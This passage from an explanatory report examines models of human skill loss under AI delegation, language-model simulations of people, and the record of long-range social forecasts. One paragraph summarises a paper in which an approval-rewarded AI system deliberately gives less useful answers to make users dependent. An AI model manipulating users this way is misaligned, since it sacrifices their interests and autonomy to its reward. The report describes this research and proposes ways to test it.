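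### How much practice is enough?

In Park and colleagues' simulation at *K* = 0.9, having people do 20% of tasks without AI raises average capability by 92%, from 0.159 to 0.305. They say this policy would preserve most human capability, but 0.305 is less than a third of full capability and barely above 0.3, the level they mark as collapse in one of their charts. Average capability passes one half only when people do 40% of tasks without AI.

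In the first equation, if people delegate a fixed share *D* and ε is negligible, capability settles at 1 − β*D*/(α(1 − *D*)), or close to zero if this is negative. To keep any skill in the long run, people must do more than β/(α + β) of the work themselves, which is 37.5% at the standard settings. If they did only 20%, capability would fall below 0.01. The simulation gives a better result, presumably because its scope setting leaves another 30% of tasks out of the AI's reach.

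The amount of practice people need depends on how fast they learn compared with how fast they forget. The four calibrations give only the rate of forgetting. The PISA fit gives both rates and implies that the minimum practice is about 24%. Over the range of learning rates that Park and colleagues consider plausible, the minimum runs from 10% to 33%. A council couldn't base a training rule for its officers on these figures. It would do better to test the officers without the AI every few months and increase their practice if their results fell.

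### How long does recovery take?

According to Park and colleagues, a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. They write in their supplement that people with no skill would take about 2,000 steps to reach half of full capability, but elsewhere in the paper they give 78 steps for recovery with the same value of ε. Solving the equation with no delegation gives 92 steps from zero, or 78 from a capability of 0.01. They seem to have reached 2,000 by assuming that learning stays as slow as at the start, but it speeds up as skill returns.

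If a step is a month, ten years of complete delegation to AI reduces capability from 0.8 to about 0.02, and eight years without AI restores it to 0.8. No step length would make recovery from a decade of delegation take centuries, because with longer steps people also forget less in that decade.

The second equation makes dependence permanent in this model. Skills return if people stop delegating, but they have no reason to stop while the AI is better than they are. A council determined to retrain its officers could do so if it had the votes and someone was left to teach them. Park and colleagues recommend protecting training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships, which they expect to speed up relearning. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25 would cut recovery from 78 steps to 28.

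The outcome also depends on how skilled newcomers are. Some of the simulations replace 2% of people at each step with newcomers of average skill at that time, which assumes that schools can teach no more than the current workforce knows. If schools instead brought every newcomer to a capability of 0.5, the average would settle at 0.2 even under complete delegation.

### What would count against the claim?

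Park and colleagues estimate *K* by dividing AI scores by human scores on four tests of general knowledge, coding, medicine and law. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, or 0.83 if a disputed bar exam result is corrected, and later models reached 0.94 to 0.96. GPT-4's ratio in medicine was 1.00, the level at which the equations have no stable state of full skill. Park and colleagues call these figures upper bounds because test scores may exaggerate how well AI does real work.

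If the threshold is real, the collapse may have begun in 2023, but we can't tell from the model when it should become visible. Someone who had delegated everything since March 2023 would have lost about 98% of the skill by October 2026 at the doctors' rate of forgetting, but only 8% at the pilots' rate. So almost any result fits the model unless a researcher chooses the rate in advance. Park and colleagues even count the modest fall in average PISA scores as support because it was smaller than the model predicted, which they take to show that older tools are safe.

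They do say that the threshold is a hypothesis derived from the model, and that only studies over time can test it. Such a study would need to choose one profession, and state the AI's capability, the rate of forgetting and the amount of delegation beforehand. Two findings would then count against the model:

- Skills decline smoothly as AI improves. The model predicts that workers will separate into a group that keeps its skills and a group that loses them, with few in between.
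- People who have lost nearly all their skill relearn quickly from the start. At the standard settings, someone at 0.02 should at first improve about nine times more slowly than someone at 0.5.

### Other models of lasting loss

Jolakoski and colleagues model how two mental abilities, accumulated knowledge and reasoning about new problems, support each other. Without AI, both settle at steady levels. AI can strengthen or weaken the support each gives the other. If AI damages reasoning but greatly strengthens its contribution to knowledge, both abilities can end up higher than before. If AI weakens that contribution enough, the steady state disappears and both abilities decline.

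The collapse occurs only if the modeller lets AI weaken the link so much that, at full strength, the effect would be at least 1.23 times as large as the link itself. Reasoning would then eventually reduce people's knowledge. Jolakoski and colleagues varied this number and had no data to estimate it. The loss is also reversible in their equations. With AI's influence removed, people return to the original levels from any starting point, and the last part of the shortfall halves about every 14 years.

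According to the model by Jolakoski and colleagues, people should take longer and longer to recover from small setbacks as collapse approaches. Researchers could look for this warning sign by testing people repeatedly after a long illness or a break from study, to see whether heavy users of AI recover more slowly than others. Jolakoski and colleagues caution that the model would first have to include random variation and differences between people.

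Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, also consider the quality of AI training data. They argue that people who rely on AI think less and produce poorer text, and that AI systems trained on that text become worse. In their view, the whole system of people and AI degenerates beyond a critical level of reliance.

Their equations don't support this claim. For a fixed level of reliance *u*, human capability moves towards a single value, (*a*(1 − *u*) + *r*)/(*bu*), where *a* and *b* are rates of growth and decay and *r* is outside help such as education. With *a* = *b* = 1 and no outside help, capability settles at 1 when *u* is 0.5 and at 0.25 when *u* is 0.8. If reliance returns to 0.5, capability returns to 1. Data quality and AI capability also have a single stable level for every *u* above zero. The threshold in Wu and colleagues' simulation is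 the point where the slope of a smooth curve changes most. To make the loss permanent, they would have to let reliance rise as skill falls, as *The enrichment paradox* does.

Several of their predictions are still worth testing, including that people who depend more on AI will write with a less varied vocabulary, and that models trained on recycled text will do worse on unfamiliar material but no worse on familiar material. Both could be true without any threshold, so only a sudden change at a particular level of reliance would support the claim of a collapse.

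People can also lose control while keeping all their skills. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* models this as growing reliance, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the adviser. An AI system rewarded for users' approval can answer as helpfully as possible, or it can give a slightly less useful answer that makes the user more dependent. The less useful answer gets less approval now, but a dependent user approves more readily later, so building dependence increases the system's total reward only if the relationship lasts long enough. In the paper's numerical example, the system's best strategy includes building dependence in sessions of 16 rounds, but not in sessions of 15.

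Each round, reliance loses a fraction δ of its value and, if the system is building dependence, gains a fraction η of the remaining distance to 1. If the system keeps doing this, reliance approaches η/(η + δ), which is one half when both are 0.01. If the system then stops, reliance halves in about 69 rounds. Reliance is permanent only if δ is zero. The other source of permanent loss is a decision the person can't undo, such as selling a home on the adviser's recommendation. Limiting the adviser's future influence would not reverse the sale.

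The central prediction is that the same system, with the same rewards, will behave differently depending on how long a user is likely to keep using it. Developers could test this by rewarding copies of an assistant for approval, training some in short sessions with no memory and others in relationships that last for months, then counting how often each copy discourages users from solving problems themselves. If the prediction is right, regularly erasing the assistant's memory would remove its incentive to build dependence. But it would not restore skills that users had already lost, such as a driver's ability to find the way alone after years of following the assistant's directions.

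## Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

The models of values and skills described so far reduce a person to a few numbers, which change by rules the modeller chose. A generative agent doesn't need such rules, because a language model produces its words and choices. The town council, for example, had to guess how much refusals would slow open choice. It could instead describe its households to a language model, offer each simulated household three homes and count the refusals.

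The count would help only if simulated households refuse homes about as often as real ones. Researchers have tested simulated people in three ways, and people often mistake success in one for success in another:

- Character: the agent behaves as its description says it should.
- Accuracy: the agent answers as the real person or group would.
- Social change: a whole simulated society develops as a real one does.

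### How to build a simulated person

Suppose one agent is a 68-year-old retired nurse who rents in the north of the town. A program that acts as the environment sends her the council's offer of a flat in the east. It searches her memory, a list of earlier events, and finds that she complained about stairs last winter. It then gives her description, this memory and the offer to a language model, which writes what she does. If she refuses, the program makes the flat available to others and adds the refusal to her memory. To simulate a population, the program repeats this for every agent and may also let them talk to one another.

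*Generative Agents* (2023), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, added planning and a reflection step in which the model draws general conclusions from an agent's memories. The researchers wrote short biographies for 25 agents and put them in a virtual town. The agents went to work, planned a party and discussed who was running for mayor, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025). To evaluate the agents, 100 people compared their answers to interview questions with answers from simpler agents and from a human author. This showed how believable the agents were, but believable agents may not act as real people would.

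Later projects are much larger. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes 8.3 billion invented or adapted personas, about one for every person alive. Each has up to 1,290 attributes, which the program draws in order so that, for instance, education depends on age, and English proficiency depends on first language and region. A persona does nothing until a language model plays it, and the paper reports 18,189 trials on its main tasks, although the project's website, *Simulating the World with 8.3 Billion Persona Agents*, calls the personas a "live population". The researchers released about a million personas. About 600,000 of these draw on records of real people, but more than half of those records are Wikipedia biographies, which few council tenants have.

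In *S²-MAS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Hong Kong built 500 million synthetic households from survey data on income, spending, assets and debts. They trained a small language model on 2.9 million examples from financial surveys to make the households' decisions, while a separate program kept the accounts.

The company Simile makes the most ambitious claims. In *The Simulation Company*, it announces $100 million in funding and "the first AI simulation of society". It says that companies already use its agents to rehearse earnings calls and test policy changes, and that it is developing a model to predict human behaviour in any situation. The announcement gives no accuracy figures, but three of Simile's founders worked on the most thorough published test of simulated individuals, described below.

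### Staying in character

The MatrAIx researchers gave ten traits to some agents and the opposite traits to others, then watched how the agents filled in surveys, talked to chatbots and used websites and apps. Another language model judged that the agents behaved as described in 366 of 400 trials, or 91.5%. This is well above the roughly 50% they would have scored if they had ignored their descriptions and always behaved the same way. The agents were least reliable when using apps.

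Other agents have done less well. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a study in which simulated adults assess Canada's AI strategy, notes that agents in an earlier simulation of vaccine hesitancy sometimes acted inconsistently with their census-based demographic profiles.

An agent can also stay in character and still be unrealistic. One described as distrustful might refuse every home the council offers, while real distrustful tenants complain but accept the second. The MatrAIx tests can't detect this, and Li and colleagues say that human studies are still needed before anyone applies the conclusions to real populations.

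### Answering as a real person would

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compares simulated people with the individuals they represent. An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, asking about their lives and their views on society. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers gave each interview transcript to a language model and asked it to answer as that person.

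The study's well-known 85% figure measures the agents' accuracy relative to people's own consistency, not the share of answers the agents got right. If someone repeats 80 of 100 answers two weeks later, an agent that matches 68 of the original answers scores 68/80, or 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) makes the same point and adds that the result covers questionnaires and set tasks, not how a person changes over time.

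An agent can also match a person's answers more often than she repeats them herself. Suppose someone gives one answer to a question 80% of the time and a second answer the other 20%. Two of her replies will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but an agent that always gave her usual answer would match her 80% of the time and score 118% (0.8 / 0.68).

A 2026 revision of the study used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reported these results on 150 survey questions:

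| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always giving the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Always giving the most common answer would score 75% on the scale that produced the 85%. Adding demographic facts, which most simulated populations rely on, barely improved that score. The interview closed half the gap between this baseline and people's own consistency, and adding survey answers closed two-thirds. So what someone says about her life can help a lot in predicting her opinions. But the people who dropped out after the first round were about 4 points harder to predict, and a simulation of a whole society has to include people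 who don't answer surveys.

The agents were much worse at predicting behaviour with money at stake. In the economic games, none of the simulations came closer to people's choices than predicting the average choice in each game. Stanford HAI had reported a correlation of 66% between the original agents' choices and those of their human counterparts, but Park and colleagues now report that the correlation within individual games averaged only 0.09. The agents could therefore hardly predict which people would be more generous. The earlier figure was probably high because people tend to give more in some games than in others, and the agents could predict those differences.

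In the five experiments, the agents with the most information ranked the effects by size well, but typically made them 4.9 times too large. Agents with only demographic facts made them 8.2 times too large, and showed a significant effect in an experiment where people had shown none. A council using such agents could therefore learn which of two letters persuades more tenants to appeal, but greatly overestimate how many would.

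Park and two other authors of the study founded Simile, and a fourth holds shares in it. They state that the study's design, data collection and first analyses were done before the company was founded, and the revisions afterward.

Studies of groups also show modest gains over simple methods. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures how far a predicted distribution of answers is from the real one. On new questions from survey series that the AI simulation had trained on, giving every group the national figures misplaced 5.6% of answers, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model and 4.5% for the simulation. The simulation correctly predicted which way groups differed 84% of the time, compared with 77% for the statistical model.

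The Hong Kong model matched 74.6% of recorded answers to financial questions, compared with 71.8% for always choosing the most common answer. Its accuracy fell to 71.2% without the household's profile and to 69.6% with another household's profile, so its predictions do depend on the household's profile. Several general-purpose models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 63.8%, did worse than always choosing the most common answer, although they were better at predicting unusual answers.

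### Do simulated societies change like real ones?

People react to one another, so simulating individuals accurately is not enough to simulate a society. MatrAIx runs every trial separately, so its personas never interact. Li and colleagues in Hong Kong simulated 12 million households, which didn't interact either. Each household decided whether to buy something for 20,000 yuan, partly or wholly on credit, and then made the same decision at 30,000 yuan with a higher credit limit. The share of households that defaulted within a year rose by 1.7 percentage points. Real banks might respond by lending less, and some people could lose their jobs as a result, but the simulation couldn't show this.

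The Hong Kong researchers also predicted a year's actual spending by 1,060 households. Their average error was 3.4% smaller than with a model in which everyone is perfectly rational, but their average prediction was 19.7% too low. They did at least compare their predictions with recorded behaviour over time, though only for separate households and a single year.

Where agents do interact, researchers have mostly compared the results with theories. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a village of 18 agents for 30 rounds, with two clans of six members each and six people who belonged to neither. The agents specialised in different work and cooperated mainly within their clans. This agreed with the sociologist Fei Xiaotong's account of rural China, in which obligations weaken with social distance. But the researchers had programmed the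 clans and a system of sharing, and they tested their predictions against the theory, not against the history of a real village.

In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), Zhou, Tang and colleagues used the method to study ethics. They placed eight agents in a prehistoric world where they could gather plants, hunt together, share food, talk, rob, fight and have children. Two agents were selfish and two cared only for their families. Two "reciprocal" agents cared for those who showed similar concern for others, and two "universal" agents cared for everyone. Children inherited their parents' moral type. The table shows, for each type, how many runs ended with at least one member alive after 80 steps.

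| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Family-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation contributes most to survival. They also argue that universal agents do best when it is hard to judge others, because nobody can mistake a universal agent's intentions. The results with hidden types fit this explanation. But reciprocal agents survived more often when agents had less time to talk, which also makes judging harder. In the standard setting, reciprocal agents did no better than selfish ones. With four runs per setting, a single run could change the ranking.

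The rules also put selfish agents at a disadvantage. Newborns start with very little health and usually need food from their parents, but Zhou and colleagues defined selfish agents as ones that have children and then don't care for them. Selfish agents had no such handicap in the older simulations of the prisoner's dilemma.

The agents mostly stayed in character. Another language model correctly identified their moral types from their behaviour 89% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The study has no data on whether real foragers would have behaved like this. Its results broadly agree with established theories of how cooperation evolved, but the language models may have learned those theories in training.

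### Where simulated people go wrong

Simulated people vary too little. On the General Social Survey, the spread of answers from Park's demographic agents was 70% of the real spread, and even the best-informed agents reached 87%. This matters most for unusual people. Suppose willingness to resist an AI system follows a bell curve among the town's 10,000 adults, and only those more than two standard deviations above average would organise a protest. The real town would have about 228 such people. A simulation with 87% of the real spread would have about 108, and one with 70% would have about 21. The simulation could therefore show the town quietly accepting its AI system because it included too few potential protesters.

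In a more extreme case, from the Hong Kong simulation, all 2,364,307 households headed by someone aged 65 or over put off the purchase at both prices. A real group of that size is unlikely to be unanimous about buying anything.

Results can also depend on wording. The Hong Kong researchers gave the same model the same financial cases in English and in Chinese. Raising the price and the credit limit by half increased average spending by 17,148 yuan in English and 1,194 yuan in Chinese. They then simulated the 12 million households in English only. Zhou and colleagues found that rewording their instructions made little difference to whether agents stayed in character, but they didn't check whether the same moral types survived.

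Language models may also recall the results they are supposed to predict. The five experiments in Park's study appeared between 2015 and 2017, long before Claude Opus 5.5 existed, so its training data could have included them. Ji and colleagues didn't tell their agents about Fei Xiaotong, but his theory is well known and the model may have learned it in training. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warned that agents might replay real events from their training data. A simulation that does this could reproduce the past very well and still fail on a policy that nobody has tried.

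Developers also train language models to be helpful and harmless, but real people often aren't. Despite an attempt to correct for this, the agents in the 2023 study were still too rational. In Park's economic games, the agents stayed too close to the choices that maximise earnings, however much the researchers told them about the person. When the researchers trained another model on participants' own choices, it became too generous instead.

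A model can play a villain if asked. Zhou's selfish agents sometimes killed one another, reasoning that another selfish agent would never help them and was a dangerous rival. But the operator who controls Tom's housing isn't labeled selfish. If the model plays an ordinary official who can refuse any tenant without giving a reason, it may make that official more patient and fair than many real ones. The simulation would then underestimate how much Tom loses by depending on the operator's goodwill.

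### Using simulations to explore

Defenders reply that a simulation can be useful without being accurate. *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a tradition of using simple models as tools for thinking. Schelling's segregation model needed no data on any real city, because it only had to show that something was possible. The MatrAIx researchers similarly argue that imperfect but varied simulated users can reveal problems in a product before real people encounter them.

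This is a good defence of some uses. Zhou's team, for example, hadn't planned the killings among selfish agents, and a table of payoffs would not have contained them. In the town, simulated tenants might discover that refusing two homes moves a household up the list. The council could check its rules for that loophole the same day, whether or not any real tenant would have found it.

Possibilities found by simulating people with language models are harder to interpret than Schelling's. His rule fits in a sentence, and anyone can check that segregation follows from it. If simulated tenants segregate, the cause might be their stated preferences, the wording of the instructions or text about cities in the model's training data. Ji and colleagues partly addressed this problem by repeating their simulation with other language models and with parts of the agents' reasoning removed. Simulations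 whose agents vary too little will also miss possibilities that depend on unusual people, so a thousand calm simulated towns are poor evidence that a real town would stay calm.

### Simulating decades

These weaknesses are worse for questions about lasting freedom. Park's participants gave their interviews in the summer of 2024, and the researchers checked the agents against answers from that summer. A simulation that runs to 2056 needs agents that change their minds over thirty years. It also needs agents to represent people who haven't been born yet, who will grow up with AI and whom no interview can yet describe.

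An agent with a fixed description is also a bad subject for a study of value lock-in. It keeps returning to its starting values, much as Anna's assistant pulled her back towards her past, so any lock-in in the simulation may result from how the modeller built it. Letting memories replace the description can cause the opposite problem. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* reports that memory deteriorates in long runs and that agents may become more alike. If diversity then disappeared, a researcher couldn't tell whether AI assistants or the simulation itself had caused it.

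The effects of exaggerated reactions also accumulate over time. In the equation for gradual disempowerment, AI ends up with 83% of decisions if people take back 2% of its decisions a year. If simulated people react five times too strongly, roughly the error in Park's experiments, they take back 10% a year and AI ends up with only 50%.

The council would do better to use simulated tenants for a question whose answer it can soon check. Before trying open choice in one district, it could interview the households there, have agents predict who will refuse which homes, and publish the predictions. A few months later, it would know how far to trust the agents and have a real figure for refusals to replace the guess in its equation.

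## How far ahead can social change be predicted?

The council will know within months whether its simulated tenants refuse the same homes as real ones. Nobody can check a simulation of lasting freedom that quickly, so the main evidence about such forecasts is how accurate earlier ones were. A fair test compares a forecast with a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing will change, because some outcomes are easy to predict without any insight.

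### Lives and opinions

Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020 on the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict how American children and their families would be doing when the children were 15. The teams had almost 13,000 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The organisers gave them the outcomes for half the families and kept the rest secret for scoring.

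A score of 0 meant doing no better than predicting the average for everyone, and 1 meant perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a parent losing a job. A basic model using four facts about each family did almost as well.

*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that scores like these are hard to compare between common and rare outcomes. Only 6% of the families used for training had faced eviction. Someone who predicted no evictions would have been right about 94% of the time without identifying any family that needed help.

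In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions were so poor. Some of what mattered happened after the researchers had collected their data, and some was not covered by any survey question, so more computing power would not have helped with either.

In a study published in 2023, a group of social scientists called the Forecasting Collaborative tested how well changes in whole societies can be predicted. This might be easier than predicting individuals, because individual surprises partly cancel out. In the first round, 86 teams made monthly forecasts for one year of matters such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias in the United States. On average they did no better than simple statistical rules, such as continuing the past trend, or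 than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they knew the subject, relied on past data and used simpler models. The tournament began in May 2020, when the pandemic made forecasting hard, but a year is also far shorter than the decades a simulation of freedom has to cover.

### World politics over 25 years

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) report the best direct test of longer forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997 about which countries would openly become nuclear powers and where borders would change, up to 25 years ahead.

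The Brier score measures the error of a probability forecast as (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The baseline in the table gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of countries that later changed. Nobody could have known that share in advance, which makes the baseline hard to beat.

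| Question | Baseline | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Experts on nuclear proliferation had half the baseline's error even when forecasting 25 years ahead. On average they gave a 72% chance to the countries that did become declared nuclear powers and 9% to the others. Experts on borders did no better than anyone else. On borders, all the forecasters had about a third less error than the baseline ten years ahead, but only about an eighth less 25 years ahead.

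The nuclear result is less impressive than it looks because it depends on three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and they describe their questions as easy ones from a calm period. Still, the study is evidence that forecasting at this range is not always hopeless.

It also shows that a good forecasting record may mean little for unprecedented events. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5%, compared with 13% among the others. The experts scored better because no weapons were used, but they would have scored worse if any had been. One outcome can't show which group judged the risk correctly. Forecasts of a permanent loss of human control to AI would have the same problem.

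### Forecasts of freedom itself

Most forecasts of political freedom look only a year or two ahead. Many use data from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project in which thousands of experts rate how democratic countries are. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* describes data on 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025.

Morgan, Beger and Glynn (2019), in *Varieties of Forecasts*, used these data to estimate each country's risk of an adverse regime transition within two years. V-Dem's *V-Forecast* defines this as a move to a lower category on a scale that runs from liberal democracy through electoral democracy and electoral autocracy to closed autocracy. About 4% of countries, or roughly 7 of the 169 in the study, make such a move in any two-year period. Morgan and colleagues report that their model predicted these transitions with good accuracy in tests.

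Accuracy can be misleading when events are this rare, because a forecaster who always says "no change" is right 96% of the time. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of the countries that will step down to a less democratic regime and 80% of those that won't. It catches five or six of the seven, but also raises about 32 false alarms, so only one warning in seven comes true. Such a model could help an organisation decide where to send election observers, but it couldn't reliably predict what would happen in any particular country. V-Dem's *The Predicting Adverse Regime Transitions (PART)* reports a 10% chance that Nicaragua would become a closed autocracy in 2019 or 2020. To test a forecast like that, researchers need many countries with similar probabilities.

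*A global model for forecasting political instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) presented a well-known model that used a few variables to identify which countries would see civil war or a democratic reversal and which would stay stable. Its forecasts two years ahead were over 80% accurate on cases from 1955 to 2003. When Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2020) tested the model again in *The Future is a Moving Target*, they found that its accuracy varied a lot over time and was relatively poor in recent years. The Arab uprisings explained only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change, which is a problem for any simulation that assumes today's causes will still hold in thirty years.

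#### What experts expected for American democracy

Experts can also overestimate political risks. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, regularly asks experts about threats to democracy in the United States. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little checked their forecasts of 69 harmful events, such as deadly violence over an election result. The experts gave these events an average probability of about 45%, but only 22% occurred.

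The average squared error, or Brier score, of the individual forecasts was 0.20. Little compares this with 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. Answering 22% every time is a tougher baseline and would score about 0.17. That baseline uses hindsight, but it beats the typical expert and ties with the median forecast of the whole group.

The experts were much better at ranking the events. Of the 16 events that the median expert gave more than a 75% chance, 13 occurred. Of the 40 with a median below 50%, only one did. After Little corrected the median forecasts for pessimism, their error fell to 0.10. But he seems to have fitted the correction to the same events he scored, so it might work less well on new ones. A modeller could reasonably use such experts to decide which dangers to simulate first, but not to set the probabilities.

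#### A ten-year forecast

Longer forecasts of freedom are rare. In 2007 Richard Cincotta and a colleague at the US National Intelligence Council made one for 2010 to 2020. Under Cincotta's theory, countries with very young populations struggle to keep liberal democracy, while those with more working-age adults have a better chance of gaining it. He used ratings by Freedom House, which classes countries as Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

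Cincotta (2021), in *Predicting the Rise and Demise of Liberal Democracy*, reports the results for three groups of countries:

- North Africa: he expected at least one of five countries to become Free. Tunisia did in 2014, although most regional experts had dismissed the idea.
- Northwestern South America: he expected at least one of three countries to become Free. None did, and Venezuela fell to Not Free.
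- West Africa: he expected Benin, Ghana and Mali all to lose their Free rating. Mali lost it after a coup in 2012 and Benin by 2019, while Ghana kept it.

In West Africa the forecast was right about two countries out of three, while a forecast of "no change" would have been right about one. Cincotta concludes that the fall of a democracy in a country with a young population is easier to predict than the rise of a new one. That conclusion is tentative because it rests on only three groups, in a decade when democracy was retreating in much of the world. The theory also did not predict that several countries with older populations, including Hungary and Serbia, would lose their Free rating. Seven months after the decade ended, Tunisia's president dismissed the government.

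#### The "end of history"

*Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022) looks further ahead than any of these. It sorts countries into 21 grades of democracy and estimates from past records how often a country moves from one grade to another. If those rates never change, the world eventually settles into a stable distribution in which highly democratic countries form the largest group, but a sizeable minority of countries remain undemocratic. V-Dem's ratings and those of another project give similar results.

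In a simplified example with two grades and invented numbers, 1% of free countries become unfree each year and 2% of unfree countries become free. The share of free countries eventually settles at two-thirds, whatever it was at the start. If the rate of loss rises to 2%, the share settles at half. The method therefore projects what would happen if past rates continued, and Bowlsby and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that they will.

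### The Limits to Growth after fifty years

The most famous long-range social simulation is probably World3, the model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. It links population, food, industry, natural resources and pollution. In simulations where the world kept pursuing economic growth, output and then population declined within the twenty-first century.

*Update to limits to growth* (2021) compared the data with four of the model's scenarios. The two closest were one in which pollution causes a collapse and one in which new technology keeps the decline moderate. For several variables, these scenarios separate clearly only after 2020. Both matched the past closely and about equally well, so we can learn little from the fit about whether a collapse will happen.

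*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted the model's parameters to fit recent data. The new version still shows overshoot and collapse in the coming decade, with most of the peaks higher and a few years later. This calibrates the model but does not validate it, because the equations already contain the delays and limits that produce a collapse, and the study changed only the numbers in them. The next ten years will be a much better test of the forecast than the last fifty were.

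### Forecasting AI, and forecasting with AI

Anyone who simulates AI futures also has to assume how fast AI will improve, and forecasters have recently tended to underestimate this. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists said 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. In July 2025 two companies announced that their systems had reached that standard. Events with an 8.6% chance do sometimes happen, but both groups also underestimated progress on several other tests of AI.

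AI systems may soon forecast as well as the best people. On ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the same institute, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 in October 2025 and the best language model had 0.101 (lower is better). From the trend, the researchers projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. The test uses questions that nobody can answer yet, so a model can't recall the answers from its training data. But most of the forecasts scored by October 2025 looked no more than a year ahead, and no AI system has a track record of forecasting 25 years ahead.

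### Why distance hurts

Small errors in a model's starting point can grow over time. Suppose a model begins with an error of 1%, and the error doubles every three years. After 15 years it reaches 32%. An error that starts at *e* takes 3 × log₂(32%/*e*) years to reach 32%. Measuring the starting point ten times as precisely reduces *e* to 0.1%, which extends the forecast from 15 years to about 25. Another tenfold improvement adds only about ten more years.

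Better measurement of democracy would therefore help, but perhaps not much at long range. BSE Focus' *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time* describes a method that detects signs of erosion in text, such as attacks on judges, even when writers use no standard phrases for them. Its designers trained it on data up to 2014 and tested it on events up to October 2025. A simulation that began from such data would start with a smaller error, but that error would grow just as fast.

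Other errors grow more slowly. If random shocks simply add up, the typical error grows with the square root of time, so looking four times as far ahead only doubles it. Some errors shrink. Suppose the town miscounts its waiting list by 100 households. The single-offer system houses 5% of the list each month, so a longer list also means more departures, and the error halves in about 14 months. Tetlock and colleagues mention this kind of negative feedback as one reason some parts of society may stay predictable for a long time.

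The error from a mistake in the rules doesn't shrink over time. If the system houses 4% of the list each month, not the assumed 5%, the forecast for the final list will be 250 households too low, however carefully the council counted at the start. This may be the bigger problem in social forecasting, because people don't agree on the rules and the rules can change, as the instability models showed.

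Errors matter most near a tipping point between different outcomes. In the equations for skill and delegation, officers who started just on one side of the tipping point became fully skilled, and those who started just on the other side lost their skills completely. An error too small to measure is therefore enough to reverse the forecast for officers who start near the tipping point, but even a large error doesn't change the final outcome for those who start far from it.

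### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper thought there was a deeper obstacle than error. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No scientific method can predict the future growth of knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second step, that the growth of knowledge cannot be predicted, is nearly a matter of logic. Anyone who had predicted in 1900 exactly how a transistor works would have discovered it then. Popper held that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results, so a more powerful simulation would not solve the problem.

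But people can predict that a discovery will be made without knowing what it will be. The forecasters of 2022 could estimate when AI would do well at the Mathematical Olympiad without knowing how to build such a system. Their estimates were poor, but the task wasn't contradictory. The third step also holds only if new knowledge would change the thing being predicted. For example, the world can't have more 40-year-olds in 2056 than it has 10-year-olds in 2026, whatever people invent.

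Popper himself said that his argument doesn't rule out every kind of social prediction. He allowed predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. So the argument rules out detailed predictions of future history, but not conditional projections or predictions of limits that no discovery would remove.

It still applies especially to AI, because new knowledge is the main thing a simulation of AI futures has to include. In the viability model of the housing office, an invention could add a move, such as quickly retraining officers after the last one has left. It could also remove one, if a new system became so cheap that the town could no longer afford an office without it. The modeller can try out both possibilities but can't list all the inventions that might matter.

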